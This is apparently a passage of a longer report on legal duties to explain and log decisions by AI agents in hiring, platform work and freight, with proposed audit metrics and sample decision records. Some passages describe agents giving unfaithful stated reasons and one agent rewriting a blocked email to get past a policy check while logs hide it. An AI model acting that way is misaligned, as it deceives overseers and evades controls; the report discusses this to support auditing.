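The Court ruled that the controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to obtain the result. Its main reason was that people have a right to contest an automated decision and cannot do so effectively if they don't understand the reasons for it. The Court added that if the real profiling produced a different result from the one CK received, the agency had to explain the difference and how it had obtained the real result.

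It is hard to read the judgment as allowing an explanation that describes a procedure other than the one actually used, even if that explanation is clear and convincing. In the terms used for reasoning traces, the explanation must be faithful, at least in its main points, and not merely plausible.

The judgment is less clear about how specific the explanation must be. "Procedure and principles" could mean a general description of how the agent treats every CV. But the Court also refers to a right to an explanation of the decision's result, and it wants the person to understand which of her data the system used. An employer that sent every rejected applicant the same paragraph about its software would be relying on the narrower reading.

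Lawyers also disagree about whether controllers must disclose formulas. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible, and it quoted official guidance that the GDPR does not necessarily require disclosure of the full algorithm. *ECJ on scoring* (2025), by the law firm Taylor Wessing, goes further than the judgment in saying that controllers must provide "detailed information on the data and formulas". An expert appointed by the Austrian court had asked for the formula, the value given to CK for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value, but the Court did not adopt this list. There is still some room to argue that a particular person needs part of the formula, because the Court held only that a formula is insufficient by itself.

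The Court gave one example: for profiling like CK's, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result. An employer can truthfully give this explanation only if it has run a counterfactual test. The wholesaler, for instance, might tell the applicant, "If your CV had shown no break between 2021 and 2023, you would probably have received an interview."

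The word "probably" adds a complication that the Court did not have to deal with. A credit formula normally returns the same score for the same data, while the wholesaler's agent can reach different decisions on two runs of the same CV. To explain a decision honestly, the wholesaler would have to say that chance played some part, in language plain enough to meet the requirement that the explanation be intelligible.

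The Austrian court had also asked whether CK must receive enough information to check that the explanation was true. It feared that a controller could otherwise provide false information. Its expert had proposed a list of scores produced by the same calculation in the six months before and after CK's score. The Court gave her no general right to such a list. It required a true explanation but left open how the recipient could verify it.

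A data protection authority or court is in a better position to check. A controller that claims the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests case by case. The Court ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. So the wholesaler could not refuse an explanation just because its supplier treats the model as confidential. It also cannot hand over raw reasoning that the supplier never released, so it would need other evidence that its explanation is true.

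### Logs and explanations under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a duty to keep logs and another right to an explanation. It classes systems for filtering job applications or evaluating candidates as high-risk. It divides responsibility between the "provider", which develops a system or has it developed, and the "deployer", which uses it. An employer that buys a finished screening product is normally a deployer. The wholesaler built its own agent on a general-purpose model, so it may well be both.

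Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The article lists no required fields for recruitment systems, so the Act does not specify whether their logs must include the CV, the prompt or the model's reasoning. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

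Human oversight is a separate duty. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output and override it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. Before using such a system on existing staff, it must inform them and their representatives.

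Article 86 applies when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects a person. If that person believes the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can require the deployer to explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken".

This right applies even if the decision is not solely automated. If a recruiter takes part, the wholesaler might fall outside GDPR Article 22 but would still have to explain what the agent contributed and why the applicant was unsuccessful. An explanation that left out the decisive factor seems unlikely to give the main elements of the decision, as Article 86 requires. Someone could still argue that Article 86 requires less than the Court required of Dun & Bradstreet, because the Act does not include the phrase "actually applied". Article 86 applies only where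 other EU law does not already provide the same right, so it is most useful when a human has taken part in the decision.

These rules were due to apply in August 2026. A package of amendments known as the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, according to a July 2026 National Law Review article. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from the logging and oversight duties, so its date may not have moved with theirs, and an employer would need to check the amended text. The delay does not affect the GDPR, under which an applicant can already ask for an explanation.

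### How long to keep the records

In Colorado, the employer must keep records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance" for three years after each decision, or longer if another law requires it. These may include the version of the technology, its change logs, and documents about changes made to reduce problems. The bill does not explicitly require the employer to save each CV or the agent's reason for rejecting it, but an employer that discarded both would find it hard to show that it had offered a proper review.

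Companies that sell the technology must keep their own records for three years after creating each one, including version identifiers and the notices of important updates they sent to customers. If a supplier replaces the model in March, an employer facing a complaint about a February rejection can at least find out that the decision came from an earlier model.

California's civil rights regulations are more demanding. They took effect on 1 October 2025 and require employers to keep applications, selection criteria and "automated-decision system data" for four years. This data includes what goes into the system and what results from using it, so employers must keep the material behind individual decisions as well as documents about the software.

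| Law | Who keeps the records | What they keep | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Provider and deployer | Automatically generated logs under their control | 6 months |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Employer | Records needed to show compliance | 3 years from the decision |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Vendor | Versions, change logs, update notices | 3 years from the record's creation |
| California civil rights regulations | Employer | Applications, selection criteria, system data | 4 years |

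Connecticut's new employment sections set no retention period. The GDPR sets no fixed period either, but it forbids keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires. A company that recruits in all these places and wants to keep every file for four years would have to justify doing so for its EU applicants.

### What applicants in the United States must receive

Before the wholesaler uses its agent on a Colorado applicant, it must clearly tell her that it uses such technology. A prominent public notice is enough. If the wholesaler rejects her, the Colorado General Assembly requires a further disclosure within 30 days. This must describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language, explain her rights, and give her a simple way to request more information. On request, she can learn the technology's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it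 used.

Nothing on this list clearly entitles her to the reasons for her rejection. "The role" of the technology might mean only that an agent screened her CV and recommended no interview, or it might include the agent's reasons for that recommendation. The attorney general must adopt rules on these disclosures by 1 January 2027, and those rules may include standards for describing the role.

She can also correct inaccurate data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The right to correction does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. If the agent misread the dates on her CV, she can have that error corrected, but not its opinion that her experience was weak.

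Colorado's definition of human review requires a trained reviewer who has authority to override the decision, considers the available primary evidence, and does not simply default to the system's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand "the principal factors used to generate the output", so the person reconsidering a rejection may learn more about its causes than the applicant does.

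Connecticut's rules focus on disclosure before the decision. For technology deployed on or after 1 October 2027, the employer must send the applicant a written notice before deciding. The notice must name the technology and its purpose, describe the kinds of personal data it will process and the sources of that data, and explain how the data "will be assessed in reaching a decision". The employer must normally also tell applicants if they are interacting directly with the technology.

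That requirement to explain the assessment could be harder to meet than it looks. The wholesaler would probably write that its agent compares experience and skills with the job description. If the agent also marks people down for career breaks, the notice is incomplete, and the wholesaler would discover this only by testing the agent before sending the notice.

Summaries of Connecticut's and Colorado's laws are easy to mix up. *Connecticut Joins the AI Hiring Law Wave*, by the law firm Moore & Van Allen, says Connecticut's act provides for explanations of adverse decisions, correction rights and an appeal with human review. Sections 7 to 13 of the act, which deal with employment technology, contain none of these, whereas Colorado's bill provides for disclosure after a rejection, correction and human review. Governor Ned Lamont signed the Connecticut act on 27 May 2026, according to *Connecticut's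 New AI Law Mandates Disclosure of Automated Employment-Related Decision Technology* (Evans, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026). The act runs to 74 pages and also covers subjects unrelated to hiring, such as AI companions and biological weapons, which probably makes it harder to summarize accurately.

In both states, the attorney general enforces these notice duties, and applicants cannot sue over them directly. Both states also let companies withhold trade secrets if they tell the person they are doing so.

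The California privacy agency's regulations on automated decision-making give applicants a right of access. They bind larger businesses covered by the state's consumer privacy law, and employers already using the technology for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027. An applicant can ask about the technology's logic and how the business used its output to make a decision about her. The regulations apply when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so they are closer to the GDPR than Colorado's law is.

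California's SB 947 covers discipline and dismissal but not hiring. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the text the governor signed on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If they rely primarily on one, a human must corroborate its output using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files, work samples or witness interviews. Employers must give the employee a written notice with the decision, and the employee can ask for a description of the data the system used about them. The law does not help the wholesaler's rejected applicant, but it would apply if the wholesaler later used an agent to decide which of its California staff to dismiss.

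### Discrimination and bias testing

An employer that sends every notice on time must still avoid discrimination. Connecticut's act amends the state's discrimination law from 1 October 2026, a year before the act's notice rules begin. Under the amendment, employers can no longer use the fact that they relied on an automated system as a defense against a discrimination complaint. A court or the state's human rights commission may consider evidence of anti-bias testing, including its quality, scope and recency, the results, and what the employer did about them.

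The last of these could help either side. If the wholesaler tested its agent and found that it marked down career breaks, the record would help its defence if it corrected the problem, and the applicant if it carried on. Under Colorado's bill, using automated technology also does not excuse discrimination, and complying with the notice and record-keeping rules is no defence.

Career breaks are not a protected characteristic like sex or age, but penalising them may screen out more women than men, because women are more likely to have taken time out to look after children. In jurisdictions that recognise claims about discriminatory effects, the applicant may not need to prove that anyone intended this. Her lawyers would compare results across many applicants, and the employer might then have to justify the criterion.

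Since 1 January 2026, amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act have barred employers from using AI in recruitment and other employment decisions if it has the effect of discriminating against protected groups. They also bar employers from using postcodes as a proxy for those groups. Employers must give notice that they are using AI, but the amendments do not require them to explain individual rejections.

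New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers tools that substantially assist or replace discretionary decisions on hiring or promotion. Before using one, an employer must have an independent bias audit no more than a year old and publish a summary of the results. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also notify candidates who live in the city and tell them which job qualifications and characteristics it will assess. The city's rules define "substantially assist" narrowly, so an employer can argue that a tool whose output counts for no more than other criteria falls outside the law.

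The audit compares results for groups defined by sex, race and ethnicity. It does not cover age or examine why an agent rejected any particular person. The wholesaler's agent could therefore pass or fail whether or not the reasons it gives are the real ones.

California's civil rights regulations likewise apply existing discrimination law to automated systems, and treat evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, as relevant to a claim. They do not explicitly require testing, but an employer that has done none would have less evidence to offer in its defence.

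### Whether the vendor or the employer holds the evidence

An employer that buys a screening tool may not have the evidence it needs. It knows whom it rejected, but the vendor may have the tool's versions, prompts and logs.

*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, has made this a serious problem for vendors too. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday's software, and that the software discriminated against him by race, age and disability. He sued Workday, not the employers. In July 2024 the judge allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

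The two rulings mean that a vendor may be sued as well as the employer, though neither decided that the software discriminates. A claim covering so many employers would need evidence about how the shared software treated applicants in general. Individual employers are unlikely to have that evidence, but they would have the job descriptions, their own settings and the final decisions, which are all needed to judge what the software did in a particular case.

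In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in California in January 2026, two job seekers allege that Eightfold's assessments of applicants are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law best known for regulating credit bureaus, and that Eightfold did not follow the rules for such reports. They do not need to show discrimination. If a court agrees with them, applicants could see what the vendor holds about them and dispute errors, and employers would have to give an applicant a copy of the report before rejecting her because of it. The vendor would then need to be able to produce a file on each person, and the employer would need to keep the version it relied on.

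The dispute is over whether the Act covers this kind of software. A credit bureau collects information from elsewhere and sells reports on people, whereas a vendor can argue that it only processes applications on an employer's behalf. That argument seems stronger for a tool that reads only the CV than for one that adds data from other sources.

Colorado's bill deals with the division more directly. In a discrimination case under state law, the court must decide how much of the fault belongs to the vendor and how much to the employer. The vendor is liable only to the extent that the employer used the product as the vendor intended, documented or marketed it, and the product materially influenced the decision. A contract clause that makes one side pay for the other's discrimination is generally void. Each side may want to show that the other caused the problem, so each has a reason to keep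 its own evidence.

The vendor must also give the employer the information needed for the employer's disclosures, and must say if it is withholding any. Connecticut has a similar rule and allows the vendor to take over the employer's notice duties by contract.

None of this helps the wholesaler much, because it built its own agent. Colorado's law does not count a company as a "developer" if it develops technology only for internal use. The supplier of a general-purpose model probably isn't one either, unless it marketed or configured the model for such decisions. The wholesaler would then have no developer to ask for documentation and would have to produce it all itself.

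### Whether a saved chain of thought would be enough

A saved chain of thought would not meet any of these duties by itself, though it would help with some.

Under the AI Act's logging rules, opening a CV and writing "reject" to the database clearly count as events. Whether the agent's written reasoning between those steps also counts is arguable, since Article 12 does not mention reasoning. Even if it does count, the wholesaler still needs a log of the agent's actions, and a customer of a hosted model may have only a summary of the reasoning to save. In Colorado, the employer needs to know which version of the system it used, and a chain of thought is a poor source for that information.

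California requires employers to keep data resulting from the system's use for four years, and the rule's wording seems broad enough to cover saved traces. If so, an employer that saves traces must keep even the embarrassing ones, and a rejected applicant's lawyers may ask to see them. Either way, the employer must keep the application and the selection criteria.

Sending the applicant the raw chain of thought would probably not satisfy the GDPR's requirement for an explanation, even if it were faithful, because the Court objected to detailed descriptions of every step. A short, readable trace that cites her missing fifth year as the cause would have a more serious flaw, because it doesn't describe what decided the outcome. The wholesaler could use the trace to decide what to test, then base the explanation on the results. The same approach would work for Article 86 if the wholesaler also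 explained what any recruiter did.

The human reviewer in Colorado's bill could also start from the trace. But the bill requires information about the factors the system used, and a model's list of reasons may omit some of them. A reviewer who reads the CV and then agrees with the trace may have repeated the agent's mistake.

A trace cannot satisfy Connecticut's notice requirement, because the notice has to arrive before the decision, when the trace doesn't exist yet. Under SB 947, a trace would be weak corroboration for a dismissal. The law defines a system's output to include any information or conclusions the system generates, so the reasons stated in a trace are arguably part of what the human has to check.

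A trace offers very little protection against a claim of discriminatory effects. The applicant's lawyers can concede that none of the agent's 400 traces mentions sex and still show that the agent invited far fewer women than men with similar experience. A trace that mentions a protected characteristic, such as pregnancy, could be strong evidence against the employer. The wholesaler would need the results of its own tests, a record of when it ran them, and some proof that it acted on what it found to answer the claim.

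## What the law requires in delivery, warehousing and freight

In logistics, the duty to explain a decision depends mainly on whether the decision affects an identifiable worker or only goods. A courier can often demand reasons when a platform suspends their account. Nobody has a comparable general right when an AI agent sends a container through one port instead of another, although customs and transport law require extensive documentation of the journey. The two kinds of decision are hard to separate in practice, because rerouting goods usually changes who works and when.

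### Couriers and drivers who work through platforms

The EU's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), has the most detailed rules for workers. It covers digital labour platforms, which are companies that organise paid work by individuals at a customer's request, at least partly online, and use automated systems to monitor those individuals or make decisions about them. Food delivery apps are the obvious example, and a haulage app that matches drivers with loads would probably qualify too. Scheduling drivers for its own containers would not make the importer a platform, and a warehouse that employs its own pickers isn't one either.

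The directive applies to systems that "take or support" decisions that significantly affect workers, including those about assignments, pay, working time and account suspensions. A platform must therefore follow the rules even if a dispatcher approves whatever the software proposes.

Platforms must tell workers in writing what kinds of decision these systems take or support, what data and main parameters they use, and the relative importance of those parameters. Platforms must also state their grounds for suspending accounts or refusing payment. Workers receive a concise version by their first working day, before any change that affects their working conditions, and whenever they ask. They can also request a detailed version. Applicants must receive the information about any system used in recruitment before the process starts.

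A platform can easily state the relative importance of distance when a formula gives it 60% of the weight, but a language-model agent contains no such number. The platform could copy the priorities from the agent's instructions, but Wang's poker agents often restated a rule and then didn't follow it. To describe the importance of distance truthfully, the platform would have to run counterfactual tests and repeat them whenever its supplier replaced the model.

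After a decision, the worker has a right to an explanation, which may be oral, and to a trained contact person who can clarify the "facts, circumstances and reasons having led to the decision". This wording looks about as demanding as the Court of Justice's "actually applied" in the Dun & Bradstreet case, since it covers the reasons that led to the decision rather than reasons that might justify it. For the most serious decisions, such as suspending or closing an account or refusing to pay for work done, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, even if nobody asks. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account.

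The worker can also ask for a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making the decision, or pay compensation if it cannot. If a driver asks for a review ten days after a decision, the platform has until day 24 to reply, but its time to correct the decision runs out on day 14. National laws may have to resolve this conflict.

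Most of the rules on automated systems protect self-employed people as well as employees. However, the rights to explanation and review exclude "business users", a term from a 2019 EU regulation for people and companies that sell to consumers through online intermediaries. This could be a large gap, since many couriers are formally self-employed. Uber's drivers may fall outside the exclusion, because the Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that Uber provides a transport service, and the 2019 regulation covers online services, which are a different legal category.

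### Where the directive has become national law

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian news report based on a count by EUobserver. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), a statement issued two days before the deadline, lists only three countries and omits Lithuania. Either Lithuania acted at the last moment or the counts use different criteria.

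Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive. As of late November, eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) also reports that about half of the countries without a law were debating one.

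Until a country writes the directive into national law, a driver generally cannot enforce it against a private company, because directives bind states. The European Commission can take late countries to court, and the court may fine them, but this doesn't get the driver an explanation. A platform may therefore have to give a driver in Milan written reasons for a suspension, while a driver in Munich is, for now, entitled only to what the GDPR and existing national law require.

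### The Uber and Ola judgments

Drivers had already won some of these rights under the GDPR. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases that drivers, most of them in the UK, had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one, they asked how Uber matched them with passengers, set fares in advance and calculated their ratings. In another, they asked about Ola's allocation of rides, its "earnings profile" and its score for how likely a driver was to be committing fraud. The third concerned drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud.

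The court largely sided with the drivers. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) reports that the court required information about the factors the systems considered and their weighting "at an aggregated level", complete enough for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision. In the data-access case, the court gave Uber one month to comply or face a penalty, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The court also found that PDF files did not count as the machine-readable copies of personal data that drivers were entitled to.

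A driver could learn from aggregated weights that ratings matter a great deal, but not whether she lost a particular ride because of her rating.

Uber and Ola argued that disclosure would damage their trade secrets. The court found that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate, because the companies could give partial information and still protect their secrets. A platform can therefore cite trade secrets to limit the detail of an explanation, but not to refuse one.

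Uber also argued that humans were involved in its deactivations. According to Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions, the court found that these reviews were only symbolic. But the court also held that the right to information about a system's logic covers only decisions made solely by automated means. Metikoš criticises this reading and notes that Austria's data protection authority took a broader one in 2020. Under the Amsterdam ruling, an employer with a genuine human reviewer could avoid having to provide this information. The new directive does not let platforms use that argument.

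In October 2023, a court found that Uber had failed to comply with the order and imposed a penalty of €584,000. That December, the Dutch regulator penalised the company for giving drivers guidance notes only in English and for answering access requests in a form that was hard to use (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber*, 2023). A platform should expect the same objection to English-only text if it sends a courier in Lyon its agent's reasoning trace in English.

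In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for suspending or closing drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 without meaningful human involvement and for telling drivers too little about these decisions. The case began with complaints from 171 drivers in France, according to Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* (2026). Uber has appealed, and told Reuters that its temporary suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivation.

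The foundation WIE International goes further in a Dutch collective claim, arguing that Uber breaches Article 22 by setting drivers' pay and assigning rides automatically. If the courts agree, Uber might have to change how it dispatches drivers as well as how it explains the results.

### Warehouse quotas and the AI Act

Several US states, including California, New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon, require large warehouse employers to disclose quotas. A quota is a work speed or number of tasks that workers must meet or risk discipline. California's law, in force since 2022, entitles workers to a written description of each quota and the possible consequences of missing it. Workers who believe a quota made them miss breaks or violate safety rules can also request their own work speed data for the previous 90 days. An employer cannot punish a worker for missing a quota it did not disclose.

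New York also requires employers to keep aggregated speed data for similar employees at the same site and to let workers see it. A picker could use this data to find out whether software had set her an unusual pace. Neither state's quota law requires the employer to explain how the software set the quota, so an employer could comply by disclosing "110 items an hour" without knowing why its agent chose 110.

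The EU AI Act's high-risk category covers systems that allocate tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics", or that monitor and evaluate workers. An agent that assigns each delivery to the next courier on a fixed list probably falls outside this category. An agent that gives fewer deliveries to couriers who have refused jobs is covered, because refusing a job is behaviour. An agent that chooses the nearest courier is harder to classify, since a courier's location may only reflect where the last delivery ended.

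The Act separately classes safety components in the management and operation of road traffic as high-risk. Software that controls traffic signals could qualify, but choosing a truck's route does not by itself make an agent a safety component. The right to an explanation in Article 86 does not cover this infrastructure category.

### Records for goods

Neither EU nor US law appears to include a general right to an explanation of why a company chose a particular route for goods. The GDPR protects natural persons, so a haulage company that loses a booking cannot use it to find out why. However, an owner-driver who trades under her own name is a natural person and might be able to ask for her data if an AI agent stops booking her. A company therefore has to check whether a decision affects individuals before treating it as one that affects only goods.

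Freight law requires records of what moved, who was responsible for it and what the declarations were based on.

| Rules | Who keeps the record | What the record covers | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU customs code | Importer and others involved in customs formalities | Documents and information behind the declaration | 3 years, generally from the end of the year |
| US customs rules | Importer | Records behind the import entry | 5 years from entry |
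| ADR agreement on dangerous goods by road | Sender and carrier | Transport document identifying the substance and its hazards | 3 months |
| US hazardous materials rules | Shipper and carrier | Shipping papers | Generally 2 years for the shipper, 1 for the carrier |

Customs officers may need to see what it cost to transport imported goods, because the EU calculates customs value partly from transport costs up to the point where goods enter its territory. The carrier's quote that the importer's AI agent accepted could therefore be part of the customs file. Officers do not normally need to know why the agent chose a particular port.

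Contracts of carriage create a different reason to keep evidence. The CMR convention, which governs most international road haulage in Europe, requires a consignment note with details such as the parties, the goods and the place of delivery. It also makes the carrier liable for delay unless it can prove an accepted excuse, such as circumstances it could not avoid. At sea, the widely used Hague-Visby Rules excuse a "reasonable deviation" from the route. A carrier whose agent diverts a ship because of congestion would want to prove what it knew at the time, and a fluent account written after the cargo owner complains would be poor evidence. Claims under both sets of rules normally expire after a year, so keeping records for three months would not be enough.

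A US rule comes closer to requiring railways to justify their routes. Those that carry certain especially dangerous materials, such as some explosives and toxic gases, must analyse the safety and security risks of their routes and practicable alternatives, choose the practicable route with the least overall risk, and document the decision. The analysis is for the regulator, and the rule gives a customer with a late shipment no right to see it.

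### A rerouted container and a cancelled shift

Suppose the importer's container is due at the congested port on Thursday, and three drivers have shifts there. The agent finds a six-day queue, diverts the container to the second port, books a train from there and cancels one driver's shift. It writes: "Container diverted. One driver fewer needed on Thursday." Both sentences are true, but they omit the agent's reason for choosing this driver, which was that she had turned down weekend work twice.

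The importer must give the shipping line a valid instruction, make sure the customs declaration matches the actual journey, and keep the documents that support the declaration. It has no general duty to explain to outsiders why it chose the second port. A customer waiting for the pump parts can demand reasons for the delay only if the sales contract or the law governing it provides for that.

The driver's rights depend on who engages her. If she is the importer's employee, the Platform Work Directive does not apply. She could use the GDPR if no human took a meaningful part in the decision and losing the shift affected her significantly. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that the Amsterdam court counted assigning rides as such a decision, but a driver with guaranteed pay would have a weaker case. Because the agent used her past refusals, the AI Act's right to an explanation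 could also cover her once it applies. If her hours are mostly unpredictable and the agent cancelled late, EU rules on predictable working conditions may entitle her to compensation, so the importer needs a record of when it told her about the cancellation.

If the driver works through a haulage platform in Italy and is not a "business user", the platform must explain the cancellation to her. If she had been the only driver booked, it would be enough to say that the customer's container went to another port. With three drivers booked, the platform must also explain why her shift was the one cancelled, including the part played by the two refusals. It probably does not have to send written reasons unprompted for a single shift, although she could argue that the cancellation affected an essential aspect of her contract. If the agent kept her off the rota for a month, that would be hard to distinguish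 from a suspension, which a human must decide and the platform must justify in writing.

She does not need the carriers' quotes to understand any of this, and the platform could reasonably keep them confidential. If she sued and disputed that the container had been diverted, a court could order the platform to produce confidential evidence it controls. If the importer's agent had chosen the driver, the platform might still be unable to explain that choice unless its contract required the importer to hand over that part of the record.

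## What to record for each decision, and how to protect the record

If the importer gives the haulage platform part of its record, that part must contain enough to explain why one driver lost her shift. The wholesaler needs a similar record for each of its four hundred applicants. Neither company can rely on what its software logs by default, because engineers mostly set up logging to find faults. It is safer to start from the conclusion an auditor has to reach and work back to the fields that would support it.

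Nian and colleagues write that conclusion as a verdict with five parts:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action under audit, c is the context in which the agent took it, ν is either "comply" or "violate" under a stated rule, r is the person or component responsible, and σ is whatever protects the record from alteration. A verdict on the container might be that the agent booked a train (s) after a failed first attempt (c), that this complied with the rule on approvals (ν), that a particular planner authorised the booking (r), and that signed log entries support all of this (σ). Each part has its own dimension of auditability, in the same order: action recoverability, lifecycle coverage, policy checkability, responsibility attribution and evidence integrity.

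### Scoring one afternoon's work

Suppose that, while handling the container, the importer's agent took 20 actions relevant to the company's rules, including queries, requests for quotes, booking attempts and a request for approval.

Action recoverability has two metrics. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Here 18 of the 20 do, for a rate of 0.90. The record omits the agent's failed first attempt to book the train and its check on what had happened. Record fidelity is the share of necessary fields that the record keeps, averaged over the recorded actions. If each action needs ten fields and the log omits two, the tool's version and the time its reply arrived, fidelity is 0.80.

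Because fidelity is measured only on the actions in the record, a company could raise a poor score by deleting the worst entries. The two figures should therefore be reported together. A complete record of this run would contain 200 fields, and the log has 18 × 8 = 144 of them, or 72%.

Lifecycle coverage is the share of a run's phases, such as retries, approvals and handoffs to other agents, that the log covers. This run had six phases: checking the queue, collecting quotes, getting approval, the failed booking, the second booking, and instructing the shipping line. The log covers five of them (0.83). The "gap burden", which measures how much work went unobserved, is two actions. Even with so small a gap, an auditor who sees only the second booking can't tell whether the first one also went through and left the importer paying for two trains.

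A log that omits a phase can also hide an attempt to get round a rule. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person to approve the new version. If the log contains only the message that went out, the agent appears to have complied from the start. They also concede that when a log has no approval phase, the metric can't show whether nobody approved anything or nobody recorded the approval. Markers at the start and end of each phase may help.

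When the text of a long run outgrows the model's input limit, the surrounding software may replace the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. If the summary omits the rule about bookings above $5,000, the agent continues without it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends recording which identifiers and constraints each compaction kept or dropped, with a pointer to the full transcript.

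Policy checkability is the share of rules that a program can check from the record. Suppose the importer has five rules, one of which bars planners from approving shipments they requested. The log records each approval and its time but has no field for the approver, so a program can check only the other four rules, and the score is 0.80.

Nian and colleagues prove that a rule is undecidable if any field it needs is missing from every log entry that could help to decide it. The proof takes only a few lines, because they define a decidable rule as one whose required fields all appear somewhere in those entries. Without a field for the approver, the importer could log a million approvals and still be unable to show that planners don't approve their own shipments. It also couldn't check any other rule about approvers, such as that they had the authority to approve shipments or had completed their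 training. Adding the field later would help only with decisions made after that.

The definition is slightly too strict. A booking above $5,000 with no approval breaks the approval rule, so an auditor who trusts that the log is complete could find that violation without the missing field. She would still need the field to confirm that any booking with an approval follows the rule.

Companies should write their rules and list the fields each rule needs before designing the log. The log should record the approver in a separate field, not only in free text. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) planted a failure in a synthetic log and searched for the relevant policy check. A text search returned 79 matches, of which one was relevant, while a query on a dedicated field returned only the relevant one. The researchers chose the queries themselves, so the gap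 is probably smaller in practice.

Assigning responsibility for an action requires a record of the whole chain behind it. For the train booking, the chain runs from the planner through the agent and the booking tool to the rail operator. If 18 of the 20 relevant actions were logged, but three of those 18 depended on approval from an unknown person, the chain is complete for 15 of the 20, or 0.75.

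Nian and colleagues set no passing score and leave the thresholds to each company. They have not yet audited a complete deployed system with their own metrics. The averages also weight every action and every rule equally. Coverage would be 0.90 whether the importer was missing two queries about a port queue or two bookings, but only the missing bookings would be serious.

### A record for the rejected applicant

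The wholesaler's record of the rejection might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Application 217, inventory analyst: reject. 14 January, 10:31 |
| Inputs as seen | Full text extracted from the CV; full job description, version 3 |
| Model | Supplier's dated version name, not "latest" |
| Instructions | Screening prompt, version 12; tool definitions, version 4 |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7; no seed; one run |
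| Retrieved documents | Internal hiring criteria, version 2 |
| Tool calls and results | Read CV 217: 1,140 words. Read job description: version 3. Write "reject" for 217: saved |
| Options available | Invite; reject; refer to a recruiter |
| Retries | First attempt to write the decision failed because the database was locked; second succeeded |
| Approval | None. Company policy, version 5, requires none |
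| Override | None to date |
| Reasoning text | Supplier's summary, saved in full. Raw chain of thought not supplied |
| Stated reason (claim, untested) | "The applicant has four years of inventory work; the description asks for five. She knows SQL. She lists no forecasting software, which the description names as desirable. Several other applicants meet every point. No interview." |

The recorded inputs must be the text that reached the model. If the software that converts PDFs dropped a line in which an applicant explained her career break, her original CV would mislead an auditor about what the agent read. The record should also give the exact model version, because suppliers often offer a general name that always points to their newest one. It should include the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, and, where the supplier supports one, the seed,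 a number that fixes the sequence of random picks.

The surrounding software can fill in every row except the last two, which contain model-written text. It can also record which options were available to the agent, but not whether the agent weighed any of them. The record lists only one CV and one job description as inputs, so nothing in it supports the sentence in the stated reason about several other applicants. An auditor would have to find out whether earlier applications were still in the model's input. If they were, the row for inputs is incomplete.

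The company should never edit the record. If a recruiter later reconsiders the application, or somebody tests the stated reason, the company should record the result in a new entry that links to the original.

### A record for the rerouted container

The container's record has more tool calls and a human approval.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Divert container to the second port, then rail. 10 March, 14:24 |
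| Inputs as seen | Order for pump parts, due 17 March; ship's position; routing rules, version 6 |
| Model | Supplier's dated version name |
| Instructions | Routing prompt, version 31; tool definitions, version 9 |
| Sampling settings | Supplier's fixed temperature; no seed; one run |
| Retrieved documents | Port congestion notice, 10 March; rail timetable |
| Tool calls and results | 13:40, port queue: six days. 14:02, road quote: $3,400, delivery 20 March. 14:05, rail quote: $5,200, delivery 16 March. 14:24, book train: confirmed. 14:26, instruct shipping line: accepted |
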